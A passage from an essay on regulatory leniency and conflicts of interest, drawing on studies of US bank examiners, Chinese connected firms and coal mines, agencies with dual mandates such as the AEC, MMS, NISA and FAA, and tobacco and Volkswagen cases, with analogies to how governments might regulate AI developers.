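Banks choose their charters, and one that plans to make risky loans may look for an easy supervisor. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to a new federal regulator in 2007 after its existing regulators had scrutinised its property appraisals and criticised one of its loan types. Without the rotation, researchers could compare state-chartered banks with nationally chartered ones, but if banks under one supervisor failed more often, it would be hard to tell whether the supervisor was lax or risky banks had sought it out.

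The rotation solves this problem because a schedule determines who examines a bank next, regardless of its condition. The researchers could then compare each bank's ratings from federal examinations with its ratings from state examinations. Anything permanent about the bank, such as its location or line of business, is the same in both and cancels out. A recession might coincide with one bank's federal examination, but other banks would have state examiners at the time, and the researchers also adjusted for conditions in each quarter. Changes in the banks' health could explain the results only if banks across the country deteriorated whenever federal examiners were due and recovered before state examiners arrived. Konisky and Teodoro could not make this kind of comparison because hospitals do not alternate between public and private owners.

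Federal examiners were considerably tougher than state examiners. When a bank switched from a state to a federal supervisor, its rating worsened by about a third of a standard deviation, measured by how much the same bank's rating normally varied over time. The table shows who made the rating changes.

| Banks | Downgrades by federal examiners | Downgrades by state examiners | Upgrades by federal examiners | Upgrades by state examiners |
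|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% | 35% | 65% |
| Shared with the FDIC | 60% | 40% | 46% | 54% |
| All | 62% | 38% | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest for the quality of a bank's management, the component that probably leaves examiners the most room for judgement. Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and made less profit under federal supervision, though they lent no less.

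The ratings gap may be an underestimate, because some banks began to adjust their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. The gap could also be partly tactical, if federal examiners marked banks down because they expected state examiners to be lenient the following year. The rotation included only banks whose latest rating was 1 or 2, so the comparison doesn't cover how state examiners treated banks already in serious trouble, when the temptation to be lenient may be greatest.

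The gap alone also doesn't show which supervisor was right, since federal examiners might have been too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence that the states were too soft. The gap was wider in states where more banks failed and where banks had repaid less of the government's rescue money from the 2008 crisis. A bank whose past ratings showed a gap one standard deviation larger was about 40 per cent more likely to end up in severe distress. The researchers acknowledge that these patterns don't prove cause, because nothing like the rotation determined which states were lenient. They nevertheless stated in the 2013 manuscript that inconsistent supervision made regulation less effective, but in the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014 they wrote only that it may do so.

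Two of the four economists worked at Federal Reserve banks when CSBS (2012), the state supervisors' professional association, sent them comments on an early version. That is some reason for caution, since the results are favorable to the Federal Reserve, among other supervisors. But the main comparison uses ratings that examiners had already given, so it doesn't depend on the economists' opinion of any bank.

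### Why state examiners were softer

Local economic conditions had the largest effect on the gap between state and federal examiners. State examiners were about 50 per cent more lenient relative to federal ones when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and about 20 per cent more lenient when house-price growth was one standard deviation lower. Agarwal and colleagues infer that state examiners worried about local jobs and lending, while federal examiners cared more about the stability of the whole banking system.

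Some state departments also seem to have lacked skill. Those that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The researchers found no link between leniency and their measures of corruption. States where many examiners moved into finance were stricter, the opposite of what one would expect if examiners went easy on banks in the hope of jobs there later. But in an earlier version, from January 2012, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that regulatory capture could explain some of the differences between states, so the causes of the gap are less certain than its existence.

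The study's analysis of fees is its closest test of fiscal dependence. State banking departments pay for supervision with a *levy*, a charge on an industry whose proceeds are reserved for overseeing it or repairing its harms. Each bank pays in proportion to its assets. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge these banks for examinations. State examiners were about 30 per cent more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards a bank one standard deviation larger than average.

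One would expect this if the departments feared losing fees, because a bank that switches to a national charter stops paying them. But a large bank also employs more people and is harder for an examiner to understand. The researchers had no figures for the fees, so they could not separate these explanations.

### Chinese companies run by former officials

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied worker deaths at publicly listed Chinese companies. Their data cover mining, chemicals, metals, oil and construction from 2008 to 2013, with 1,332 deaths in 1,475 company-years. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held an equal or higher post in provincial or central government. This measures personal ties, so it can pick up favours even if the government itself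 gains nothing.

Connected companies averaged 0.084 deaths a year per thousand employees, compared with 0.024 at the others. In the researchers' preferred estimates, which allow for other differences between the companies, the death rate at connected companies was two to three times the rate at the others. The pattern also held when they compared the same company in years with and without a connected executive.

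Fisman and Wang's evidence about enforcement comes mainly from newspaper reports of major safety violations. In years without a fatal accident, politically connected companies had fewer such reports than other companies, despite their worse safety record. In years with a fatal accident, both groups had the same rate of reports. Over the 30 trading days after a death, a connected company's share price fell by up to 9 per cent relative to an unconnected one's, and the company was less likely to keep its connected executives. Fisman and Wang conclude that connections helped companies avoid the cost of safety measures before an accident but gave them little protection afterwards.

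The study's main weakness is that companies choose their executives. A company about to expand into dangerous work might hire a former mayor to help with permits, and the work would then cause the deaths whether or not any inspector was lenient. The researchers' own model predicts that companies with high safety costs gain the most from such a hire. They looked for signs of this and of hidden deaths and found little evidence of either, but they still call their results suggestive. They also cite a 2014 study by Dong and colleagues as evidence for the opposite view, that political ties can improve the treatment of workers because politicians care more about them than business owners do.

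State ownership doesn't seem to explain the deaths. The state held a much larger share of connected companies than of unconnected ones, but the results hardly changed when Fisman and Wang adjusted for its holdings. Regulators may have responded more to the people in charge than to the government's financial interest.

Regulators' incentives also seem to matter. From 2005, some Chinese provinces passed "no safety, no promotion" laws, which let local officials advance only if their area met a target for workplace deaths. Death rates fell after the laws passed, mostly at politically connected companies. Provinces with a lot of coal mining were more likely to pass such a law, so other differences between provinces may have contributed to the fall. An official whose promotion depends on the number of reported deaths also has a reason to hide some deaths. *Outside the Magistrate's Shadow* (Yang,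 2026) studies news media that local officials don't control as a way to monitor those officials.

### Coal mines under local control

In another Chinese study, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, Jia and Nie (2011) examined the country's major state-owned coal mines from 1995 to 2005. The mines remained state-owned throughout, but control over them moved between levels of government. In March 1998 the central government handed management of the mines to the provinces. In February 2001 it set up a national agency and took back safety supervision.

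Death rates rose sharply during the three years of provincial control. Each province had a vice-governor responsible for industrial safety, and during those years the death rate was about twice as high where the vice-governor was a native of the province. Jia and Nie argue that a native already has local contacts he can trust, which makes it easier to make an illegal arrangement with a mine.

In their theory, a provincial government receives part of the tax on coal and can let a mine use a cheap but dangerous method in return for a bribe. As its share of the tax rises, it gains more from the extra output and becomes more willing to make the deal. But the study compares periods of local and central control, which differ in more than tax revenue, so it can't separate the effect of a province's desire for revenue from that of its officials' desire for bribes.

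Control changed in every province at once, so anything else that happened across China between 1998 and 2000 might also have raised the death rate. The comparison between native and outside vice-governors is more convincing because both kinds held office in the same years. Jia and Nie also found no sign that death rates were already diverging before the change. In the version published in 2017, they described local control more cautiously as "correlated with" higher death rates, but again reported a larger rise under native officials.

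Central supervision has not ended lax enforcement. A gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi province killed at least 82 people in May 2026, and rescuers found that more than 100 of the miners underground were unregistered, according to Caixin Global's *China mine blast exposes illegal labor, untaxed coal trade* (2026). Illegal sales of coal beyond the permitted output earned an estimated 700 million yuan a year in profit. Nobody paid tax on that coal, so if local officials overlooked the illegal mining, they did not do it for the tax revenue. Caixin Global's *Deadly mine blast exposes hidden operations in China's coal sector* (2026) reports that the national mine-safety regulator had closed 510 hidden mining areas since 2023, and that private and smaller mines were among the most frequent offenders. This may be evidence against the idea that state-owned mines are the least safe, but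 it doesn't account for how many mines of each kind there are or how closely inspectors watch them.

### What carries over to AI

There are far fewer AI developers than banks or water utilities. In Fisman and Wang's data, 199 company-years, or 13.5 per cent, included at least one death. If six frontier developers had serious accidents at the same rate over six years, only about five company-years would include one. A researcher would have to divide those five between developers with and without government ties, and a single bad year at one company could reverse the result.

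Smaller failures would be easier to count. The largest gap between public and private water utilities was in monitoring violations, and AI laws that require incident reports create similar duties. Researchers could count late or missing reports and compare how regulators responded to each developer. But a regulator might be strict about late reports and still hesitate to take a profitable model off the market.

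The design of the bank study could also work for AI if two government bodies, such as CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the same models under the same rules. If their verdicts consistently differed, one would be more lenient than the other. They would need to test the same version of each model, because a developer can change a model much faster than a bank changes its business. They would also need to agree on a scale. The bank examiners shared a scale and still disagreed, most of all about management, and judging whether a model is too dangerous to release probably leaves even more room for leniency.

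In both the bank and the coal-mine studies, officials close to an industry were easier on it than officials with wider responsibilities. A host government is similarly close to its own AI developers. After a state examination, a state-chartered bank can expect a federal examiner at the next one, but no international body has the power to examine an AI developer.

Rare disasters are harder to study this way. Regulators and companies often become more careful after people die, as the connected Chinese companies discovered. Gowrisankaran, Lutz and Burgess (2015) found a similar reaction in American underground coal mines. In the second year after a mining disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state were between 18 and 80 per cent lower, and productivity was 11 per cent lower. The researchers estimated that the lost output cost about two and a half times as much as the extra safety was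 worth. Mining has had enough disasters for researchers to measure that response. The first AI disaster could also be the largest, in which case greater care afterwards would come too late to prevent the worst harm.

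## Agencies that promoted and policed the same industry

An agency has a *dual mandate* when the law requires it both to promote an industry and to police it. Legislators often create one when an industry is new, because the few people who understand the technology already work in the same office. The agency's director must then weigh the industry's growth against public safety each time staff ask for more time to examine a design. CAISI is in a similar position because it tests AI models from inside a department that promotes American business, although it cannot block a model.

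Official inquiries have blamed failures in nuclear power and offshore oil at least partly on combining promotion with safety regulation. Critics made the same complaint about American aviation. But of the four agencies in these histories, only the US Minerals Management Service collected large sums for the treasury. The other three show how promoting an industry can weaken a safety regulator even when the government earns little from that industry.

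### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for continuing the nuclear weapons programme, encouraging private companies to build power reactors, and protecting the public from those reactors. The AEC earned some money by enriching uranium for reactor owners, but it spent far more on research to get the industry started. Its staff had a professional interest in the technology's success.

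Critics focused on emergency cooling. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its water, the fuel stays hot enough to melt even after the chain reaction stops, so an emergency system has to pump in more water. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water never reached the model core. The AEC adopted interim standards and kept licensing reactors. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the standards were good enough.

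Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, though no disaster had forced it to. The hearings had damaged the AEC's reputation, and the oil crisis had persuaded the government that it needed an agency to develop every kind of energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection in January 1975, and another new agency took over research and weapons.

Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate saw signs that the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff but not its duty to promote nuclear power.

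The NRC has remained separate for half a century, but it is under pressure to consider promotion again. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to weigh the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The following month he dismissed one of the five commissioners. These changes make the NRC accountable for delays as well as accidents, though they don't give it a commercial stake in reactors.

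### The Minerals Management Service

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to collect revenue from oil companies, after an official commission found that the government was losing hundreds of millions of dollars they owed it. MMS also leased the seabed, approved drilling plans and inspected the rigs. In the years before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, it collected an average of roughly $13 billion a year from leases at sea and on land, about 0.5 per cent of federal revenue. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico.

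According to the Institute for Environmental Diplomacy and Security (2021) at the University of Vermont, one MMS programme, with about 900 staff, handled offshore leasing, permits and enforcement, while another collected the revenue. The agency's leases supplied about 27 per cent of the oil and 15 per cent of the natural gas produced in the United States. Inspectors therefore worked more closely with the staff who leased the seabed than with those who collected the revenue.

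Reports written for MMS had repeatedly warned about blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. In 1991 the agency suggested requiring operators to adopt a formal safety management system, but the industry objected and the systems remained voluntary for nearly twenty years. MMS also did not require the test that shows whether the cement at the bottom of a well is holding back oil and gas. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon carried out that test on 20 April 2010 and misread the result. The well blew out, killing 11 workers and causing one of the largest oil spills in history.

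President Obama's commission on the spill concluded that MMS had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the start, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The commission also blamed a lack of skill. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reported that commission staff described out-of-date training, too few resources and a cosy relationship with the industry. Co-chairman Bob Graham said that regulators "were consistently outmatched", KUNC (2011) reported, and the commission wanted a more independent safety office with enough money to pay first-rate engineers. Even an agency that collects no revenue can be outmatched if its inspectors don't understand the wells they inspect.

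The Interior Department had already begun to break up MMS. Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* describes how the department moved revenue collection to a new office under a different assistant secretary. In 2011, the department divided the rest of MMS between a leasing bureau and a safety bureau. The Secretary of the Interior made the split by order, and Congress never wrote it into law, so a later secretary could reverse it.

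Secretary Doug Burgum's order of 10 July 2026, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, put leasing and safety back under one director but left revenue collection separate. The department argued that this separation prevents any conflict over money and that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed the companies. It also argued that the two bureaus duplicated each other's managers and computer systems, and that the stricter safety rules written since 2010 remain in force.

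The department's first argument is weak, because MMS had also kept its revenue staff in a separate programme. The conflict lay at least as much between leasing and inspection, which the order has now rejoined. The second argument is right that BP and its contractors caused the blowout, but it doesn't explain why the government failed to make them work more safely. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that former investigators of the disaster had warned that the merger could harm oversight.

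It is too early to tell whether inspections will suffer. The Interior Department counted about 11,980 inspections of offshore oil and gas structures in 2025, or around nine for each of the nearly 1,300 structures it oversees, and it has ordered the new director to expand the inspection programme. But the administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20 per cent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, posted by Rep. Huffman's office. If the cuts include inspectors, they may weaken inspections more than the merger does.

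### Japan's nuclear safety agency

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power so that Japan could import less fuel. NISA itself had no duty to promote nuclear power, but officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, so an inspector's next superior might be responsible for getting reactors built. Private utilities owned the plants, and the ministry cared more about a secure energy supply than about tax revenue.

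In July 2012 the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima disaster reported that NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the level of the site could cut off all electricity at the plant. NISA did not make TEPCO protect the plant against this. It also did not tell the utilities about measures American regulators had introduced after the attacks of September 2001 to help plants cope with a loss of power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the site, three reactors melted down and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

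In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA. It has five commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry. It wrote stricter rules and applied them to existing reactors, which kept most of them shut for years. In November 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because an active fault might run beneath the Tsuruga 2 plant. The refusal kept the owner from running a reactor that the government wanted back in service, so it is better evidence of the authority's independence than its legal status is.

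But the economy ministry has recovered some of its influence. Since June 2025 it has decided how long reactors may operate, and it can allow some to run for more than 60 years by not counting the time they spent shut down. The authority still judges whether an old reactor is safe. One of its commissioners voted against the new system in 2023, but the others outvoted him.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

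The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both to make flying safe and to promote civil aviation. The FAA also has a financial interest in the industry's growth, because taxes on tickets and fuel pay for much of its work. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board, critics accused the agency of letting cost-cutting affect safety. Lunken recalls in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* that the transportation secretary then asked Congress to reconsider the dual mandate.

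Congress removed most of the promotional language that October. One senator said the bill "eliminates the FAA's so-called 'dual mandate'", according to the Congressional Record. But the members of Congress who negotiated the final text wrote in their report that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions, only to address "public perceptions" that its duties might conflict. They also kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The reform made safety the highest priority in law, but the people who certify aircraft continued to work much as before.

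The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets selected employees of the manufacturer approve designs on its behalf. By 2016 it had delegated 87 per cent of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down if just one sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

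Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. An 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had raised concerns inside the company in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but had not told the agency. The staff also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request, and concluded that the FAA had been a victim of regulatory capture.

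Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman was a Republican, ran its own investigation and reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran these tests after the crashes, while deciding whether the plane could fly again.

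Auditors at the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. They also found that the system did not make Boeing's delegated staff independent enough. On their account, the failure could happen without any official wanting to help Boeing, because the FAA depended on the company for knowledge that it did not receive.

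The crashes led to firmer reforms than the 1996 law had. HSToday reported that the FAA itself decided whether the redesigned aircraft complied with its rules, instead of delegating those decisions to Boeing. The FAA cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020, and Congress tightened the certification law a month later. But in September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. Two of the auditors' 14 recommendations are still listed as open, including one on how to assess new technology in old aircraft designs, the problem that MCAS posed.

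### Britain and Norway

In the 1980s Britain's Department of Energy both licensed North Sea oil production and inspected the platforms. An official committee considered this arrangement in 1980 and recommended keeping it, although its two trade-union members dissented. On 6 July 1988 workers on the Piper Alpha platform started a pump without knowing that a colleague had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, killing 167 people. The disaster led Britain to end the department's dual mandate.

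Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the department's inspections had been too superficial to test how the platform managed safety. An inspector who visited weeks before the disaster missed faults in the paperwork that should have told the crew the pump was out of use. In 1991 the government moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no part in licensing oil production. Each operator had to write a "safety case" identifying the ways its platform could kill people and showing how it controlled those dangers. The platform could not operate until the executive had accepted the safety case.

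No British platform has had a comparable fire since. But Britain changed the regulator and the method of regulation at the same time, so it's hard to say which mattered more. The government also had less oil revenue at stake by then. That revenue had fallen from about £12 billion in 1984-85, around 8 per cent of government receipts, to about £2 billion in 1990-91.

Norway is a better test because its government had far more money at stake. It takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits in tax and owns two-thirds of the largest producer, Equinor, so it receives about 93 per cent of Equinor's profits from Norwegian oil. In the earlier illustration, a government with a share that large would drop many worthwhile rules unless it bore nearly all the harm. Yet Norway has had a separate offshore safety regulator since 2004, and no disaster that year prompted its creation.

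The tax system helps explain this. Companies deduct their safety spending from taxable profit, so the state in effect pays for most of it. The state also loses most of the income when an accident stops production, which gives it something close to the encompassing interest that Olson described. And because Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund and spends only a small share of it each year, shutting a platform for a few months does not force ministers to cut spending on schools or hospitals.

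An AI developer's lost sales may be harder to recover than an oil company's. Oil left in the ground during a shutdown can be sold later, but an AI model delayed for six months may have to compete with a better one. A government that takes most of the profit from AI could therefore lose more from a long delay than Norway does from a closed platform.

From 1972 to 2003, a single body in Norway, the Petroleum Directorate, managed the country's oil resources and regulated safety. For most of that time, though, it answered to the labour ministry on safety and to the oil ministry on resources. In 1980 the Alexander Kielland, a floating hotel for oil workers, capsized, killing 123 people. Over the next two decades or so, while the directorate still handled both jobs, Norway had no offshore accident on that scale.

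A separate regulator can still be too slow to act. In 2019 the country's auditor general found that the regulator's supervision had limited effect in the cases examined, and that the regulator was slow to use its stronger powers when companies failed to fix problems.

### What made the difference

These histories give little evidence that governments become more lenient as they earn more from an industry. The US Minerals Management Service brought in a tiny share of federal revenue and regulated badly, while Norway depends heavily on oil and regulates it fairly well. These are only two countries, and they differ in many other ways, but a government can evidently earn a lot from an industry and still regulate it strictly.

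Expertise seems to have mattered more than which department the regulators belonged to. The inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico did not understand deepwater drilling well enough, and the FAA did not understand MCAS. The British safety case system deals with this partly by making companies do the analysis, but the regulator still needs engineers who can tell a good analysis from a bad one. Without them, companies are left to judge their own safety, much as Boeing was when the FAA delegated work to it.

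Workers can also act as a check. In Norway, unions help write safety rules, and elected safety representatives can stop work they consider immediately dangerous. Unlike inspectors, these representatives are on the platform every day and could be killed in an explosion. President Obama's commission reported that between 2004 and 2009 the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies worked in both. Differences in equipment, weather or record-keeping could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

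The legal form of a reform affects how long it lasts. Congress created the NRC by statute, and the commission still exists as a separate body. A secretary's order split MMS, and another secretary's order reunited most of it sixteen years later. But a statute does not stop a government from restoring some of the pressure to promote an industry while leaving the regulator formally separate, as the NRC's new deadlines and the Japanese ministry's control over reactor lifetimes show.

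### The cases that inquiries miss

Commissions usually investigate agencies only after a disaster, so their inquiries cover a biased sample. Suppose that a country has 50 safety agencies, 40 of them with dual mandates, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of a disaster over twenty years, whatever its mandate. On average, five agencies will have a disaster, four of them with dual mandates. The inquiries into those four will find a conflict of interest, and readers may conclude that it caused the disasters, even though the mandate had no effect on the risk.

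To learn whether separation makes a difference, one has to compare disaster rates at agencies with and without it. The cases above include failures after separation, at Three Mile Island and in the certification of the 737 MAX, and long periods of success without full separation, as in Norway after 1980. American aviation also improved without full separation. The Senate Commerce Committee cites an FAA estimate that deaths per passenger on commercial flights fell by 95 per cent in the 20 years before 2018. This decline came after Congress changed the FAA's mandate, but Congress had said it wasn't changing the agency's functions, and the FAA was already delegating work to manufacturers.

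Hindsight adds to the problem. An investigator who knows that a valve failed can search thousands of pages for a warning about that valve, without counting the warnings about valves that never failed. Investigators of the same event may also disagree. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares four separate inquiries into that disaster, including one the prime minister set up to be independent of the existing nuclear administration. The parliamentary inquiry thought the earthquake might have damaged one reactor before the tsunami arrived, while TEPCO blamed the tsunami, which it said was larger than anyone could have expected. The regulator's share of the blame differs between these explanations.

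Reorganising an agency also appeals to politicians because they can announce it within weeks. Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, disputes the common view that competing missions explain the failures of MMS, NISA and the American bank regulators. In his 2012 doctoral dissertation, he noted that policymakers responded to all three failures by overhauling the regulators because they assumed the mixed roles were at fault. He argues that daily operations, politics and outside conditions also shape how such agencies perform. Politicians who want more drilling will press a regulator to approve it, whichever department the regulator belongs to.

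Combining roles can improve regulation. Carrigan recounts that after the 2008 financial crisis, supporters of the US Federal Reserve, which supervises banks and sets interest rates, argued that its contact with banks helped it judge when to lend to them in an emergency. Opponents pointed to the large banks that had failed under its supervision. An agency that both tested AI models and helped companies develop them might similarly learn things that an outside inspector would miss, but it might also come to see problems as those companies do.

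Carrigan's later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), avoids the bias of looking only at disasters by comparing a broad set of US federal agencies. He found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, apparently mainly because they more often had to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies, such as helping and disciplining them at once. This is the best general evidence against dual mandates, and it is compatible with his doubts about MMS, because a structure can hurt agencies on average without having caused a particular disaster. But an agency with many programmes doesn't necessarily both promote and police an industry, and its year-to-year performance is only a rough guide to how often it will let a catastrophe happen.

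## Governments that depended on tobacco, car and technology firms

Most of the agencies that both promoted and policed an industry earned little from it. Other governments have had far more money at stake: the American states that receive tobacco money, the German state of Lower Saxony, which owns part of Volkswagen, and Ireland, which taxes some of the world's largest technology companies. Foreign regulators also judged Volkswagen and the technology companies, which gives some idea of how their home regulators would have acted alone.

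### The tobacco settlement

In November 1998, 46 American states settled their lawsuits against the largest cigarette companies over the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies accepted limits on their marketing and agreed to pay the states every year indefinitely. The payments rise with inflation and fall when Americans buy fewer cigarettes. Each state gets a fixed share of the national total, so if smokers in a state with a 2 per cent share quit and the total falls by a dollar, that state loses 2 cents. It loses much more from a federal measure that reduces smoking across the country.

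The settlement also gave states a reason to protect the companies they had sued. Small cigarette makers that had not signed could undercut those that had, so the states passed laws requiring the non-signers to set money aside for future claims. A state that enforces its law carelessly can lose part of its settlement payment. The large companies thus got the protection from new rivals that Stigler described.

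US states will collect about $7 billion from tobacco settlements and $14.7 billion from tobacco taxes in fiscal 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. They will spend $728.6 million, or 3.4 per cent of that revenue, on preventing tobacco use and helping people quit. The campaign's *Broken Promises to Our Children* puts this at 22 per cent of what the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. Only Maine spends the full amount.

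States may spend little on prevention because it competes with schools and roads for money and its benefits take years to arrive, not because they want people to keep smoking. Cigarette taxes also reduce smoking, but they bring in revenue. The campaign estimates that an extra $1.50 a pack in every state would prompt 860,300 adults to quit within a year and raise more than $6 billion. States have raised these taxes many times since 1998, even though lower sales shrink their settlement payments. They seem much more willing to reduce smoking when it brings in money than when it costs money. A government might likewise welcome fines and licence fees from AI companies while neglecting its incident response team.

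### A smaller bond for Philip Morris

In March 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To delay payment while it appealed, the company had to post a $12 billion bond guaranteeing the money if it lost. It warned that it could not both post the bond and make the $2.6 billion settlement payment it owed the states on 15 April.

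The attorneys general of 37 states and territories asked the judge to lower the bond, according to Associated Press' *Judge asked to lower tobacco bond in Illinois lawsuit*. Washington State Attorney General Christine Gregoire, a lead negotiator of the settlement, denied that she was trying to "bail out big tobacco". The attorneys general argued that a missed payment would hurt public health programmes, which received more than half of that year's settlement money, and that the Illinois smokers might also get nothing if the company went bankrupt. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids replied in *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…* that only 4 per cent of the money went to tobacco prevention. Both figures could be right, because health programmes also include medical care for poor families.

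The judge cut the bond to $6.8 billion the day before the payment was due, and Philip Morris said it would pay on time. KFF Health News' *Illinois Judge Reinstates $12 Billion Bond for Philip Morris Appeal* reported that he restored the $12 billion bond in August, after an appeals court held that he had broken the rules. In September the Illinois Supreme Court again cut the bond almost in half, and two years later it threw out the verdict.

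The officials gave the payments as their reason, which is unusually direct evidence that depending on an industry's payments can change what public officials do. But they did not ask the judge to reduce the damages, and they threatened to sue Philip Morris if it missed the payment. They wanted the company to stay solvent, even if that made it less certain that the smokers could collect. After a costly AI incident, a government that relied on the developer's payments might likewise support letting it set aside less money for victims.

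Revenue alone doesn't explain which states signed the brief. California stood to lose the most, $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*. It was also counting on borrowing against future settlement payments to cut its budget shortfall by $4.5 billion, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. Yet California, New York and Illinois did not join the brief, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*. Florida and Texas also stayed out, but they had separate settlements with the industry.

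### Governments that own cigarette companies

Japanese law requires the government to own more than a third of Japan Tobacco, one of the world's largest cigarette companies. The finance ministry oversees the tobacco industry under a law whose stated aims include the industry's sound development and stable tax revenue. In 2017 the health ministry proposed banning smoking indoors everywhere except in very small bars. Members of the governing party objected, and parliament's 2018 law exempted existing bars and restaurants with up to 100 square metres of customer space. The exemption covered more than half of all bars and restaurants.

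The shares may have contributed to that result, but restaurant owners and tobacco farmers also lobbied against the ban. Tobacco taxes bring in roughly ¥2 trillion a year, about fifteen times the government's dividends from Japan Tobacco, so the treasury would have had nearly as much to lose from the ban even if it had owned no shares.

Scott Hogg, Sarah Hill and Jeff Collin compared state-owned tobacco companies in different countries and described cases where public ownership did not block tobacco control. Thailand's government owns the country's main cigarette maker, but it banned tobacco advertising in 1992 and in 2019 became the first in Asia to require plain packaging. Self-interest may have been one reason for the advertising ban, since foreign brands were then entering the Thai market and newcomers need advertising more than an established monopoly does.

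State ownership of the tobacco industry seems to have delayed tobacco control in Ethiopia. The government signed the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 2004, but parliament took more than a decade to approve it. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* attributes this partly to the state's ownership of the only tobacco producer, which officials justified by its taxes and jobs. Japan Tobacco bought control of that producer in 2016 and 2017. Hirpa, Ralston and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 officials for *‘They have a right to participate as a stakeholder’* and found that the government still habitually consulted the industry after the sale. Ethiopia nevertheless passed a strict tobacco law in 2019.

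Vietnam's government owned most of the country's tobacco industry while it was considering a tobacco law. Higashi, Khuong and colleagues (2011), in *The development of Tobacco Harm Prevention Law in Vietnam*, identified the health, finance and trade ministries as the main players, so the ministry that wanted less smoking had to negotiate with those responsible for revenue and industry. The national assembly passed the law in 2012. Bangladesh's government holds only a minority stake in the leading cigarette company, yet Abdullah, Wagner-Rizvi and colleagues (2022), in *‘A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company’*, found that a guideline to limit the industry's influence had stalled, and described close relationships between officials and tobacco companies. The size of a government's stake therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how strict it will be.

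### Volkswagen and Lower Saxony

The German state of Lower Saxony owns about 12 per cent of Volkswagen and has 20 per cent of the votes. Major decisions need more than 80 per cent, so the state can veto them. Two of its ministers usually sit on the supervisory board, which appoints the company's executives. Volkswagen also employs more than 100,000 people in the state.

Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by driving diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted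 15 to 35 times the American limit and another up to 20 times.

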